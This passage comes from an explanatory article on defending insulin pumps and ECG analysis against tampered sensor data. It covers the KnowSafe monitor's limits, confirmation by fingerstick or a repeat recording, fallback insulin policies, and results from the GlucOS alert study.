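These nights had no meals or exercise, which makes glucose much easier to predict than during the day. *KnowSafe* also assumes trustworthy sensor data. When the researchers attacked the sensor as well, they used the cumulative detector to find the false readings and estimated the true glucose from earlier data. The success rate fell only to 88.7 percent, but the share of simulations in which glucose went below 70 rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent. The overall success rate therefore understates the loss of protection against low glucose.

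The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew how *KnowSafe* worked and held back whenever an attack would have triggered it. Glucose stayed in range every time. However, the attacker did not search for inputs that would make *KnowSafe*'s own predictions wrong, so the result does not show that the system would withstand an optimised attack.

### Asking a person to confirm

A patient can check a suspicious glucose reading with a fingerstick, and a technician can repeat a suspicious ECG. An attacker who controls only the original signal cannot alter these new measurements. But few people would do 14 extra fingersticks a day, and frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. An attacker might also trigger false alarms on purpose until the patient turns the detector off.

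One solution is to request a fingerstick only when the result would change the treatment. A pump could, for instance, request one only when a flagged reading would add more than 1 unit of insulin. If one flag in ten met that condition, the 14 daily requests would fall to one or two. False readings that hide a low add no insulin and so would not meet the condition, so a flagged reading should also prompt a fingerstick when the patient feels symptoms or has recently taken a large dose.

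The system also needs a safe response if nobody answers. Stopping insulin protects against an overdose, but it can harm someone whose glucose is already high. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, so it is usually safer to pause insulin briefly and then return to a modest background dose.

Warnings can help even without an attack. In the *GlucOS* study, six students with type 1 diabetes received an alert when a straight line through their last 20 minutes of readings predicted low glucose within 15 minutes. Over two months, their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. The study had no comparison group, and the alerts relied on genuine readings. Five of the six changed the alert settings, which suggests that people differ in how many warnings they will accept.

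ECGs usually allow more time for confirmation. Before paying for an expensive procedure, an insurer could ask for a new recording made by someone with no financial interest in the result. This would protect against an altered file no matter how well the perturbation was hidden, although an intermittent arrhythmia may be absent from the second recording.
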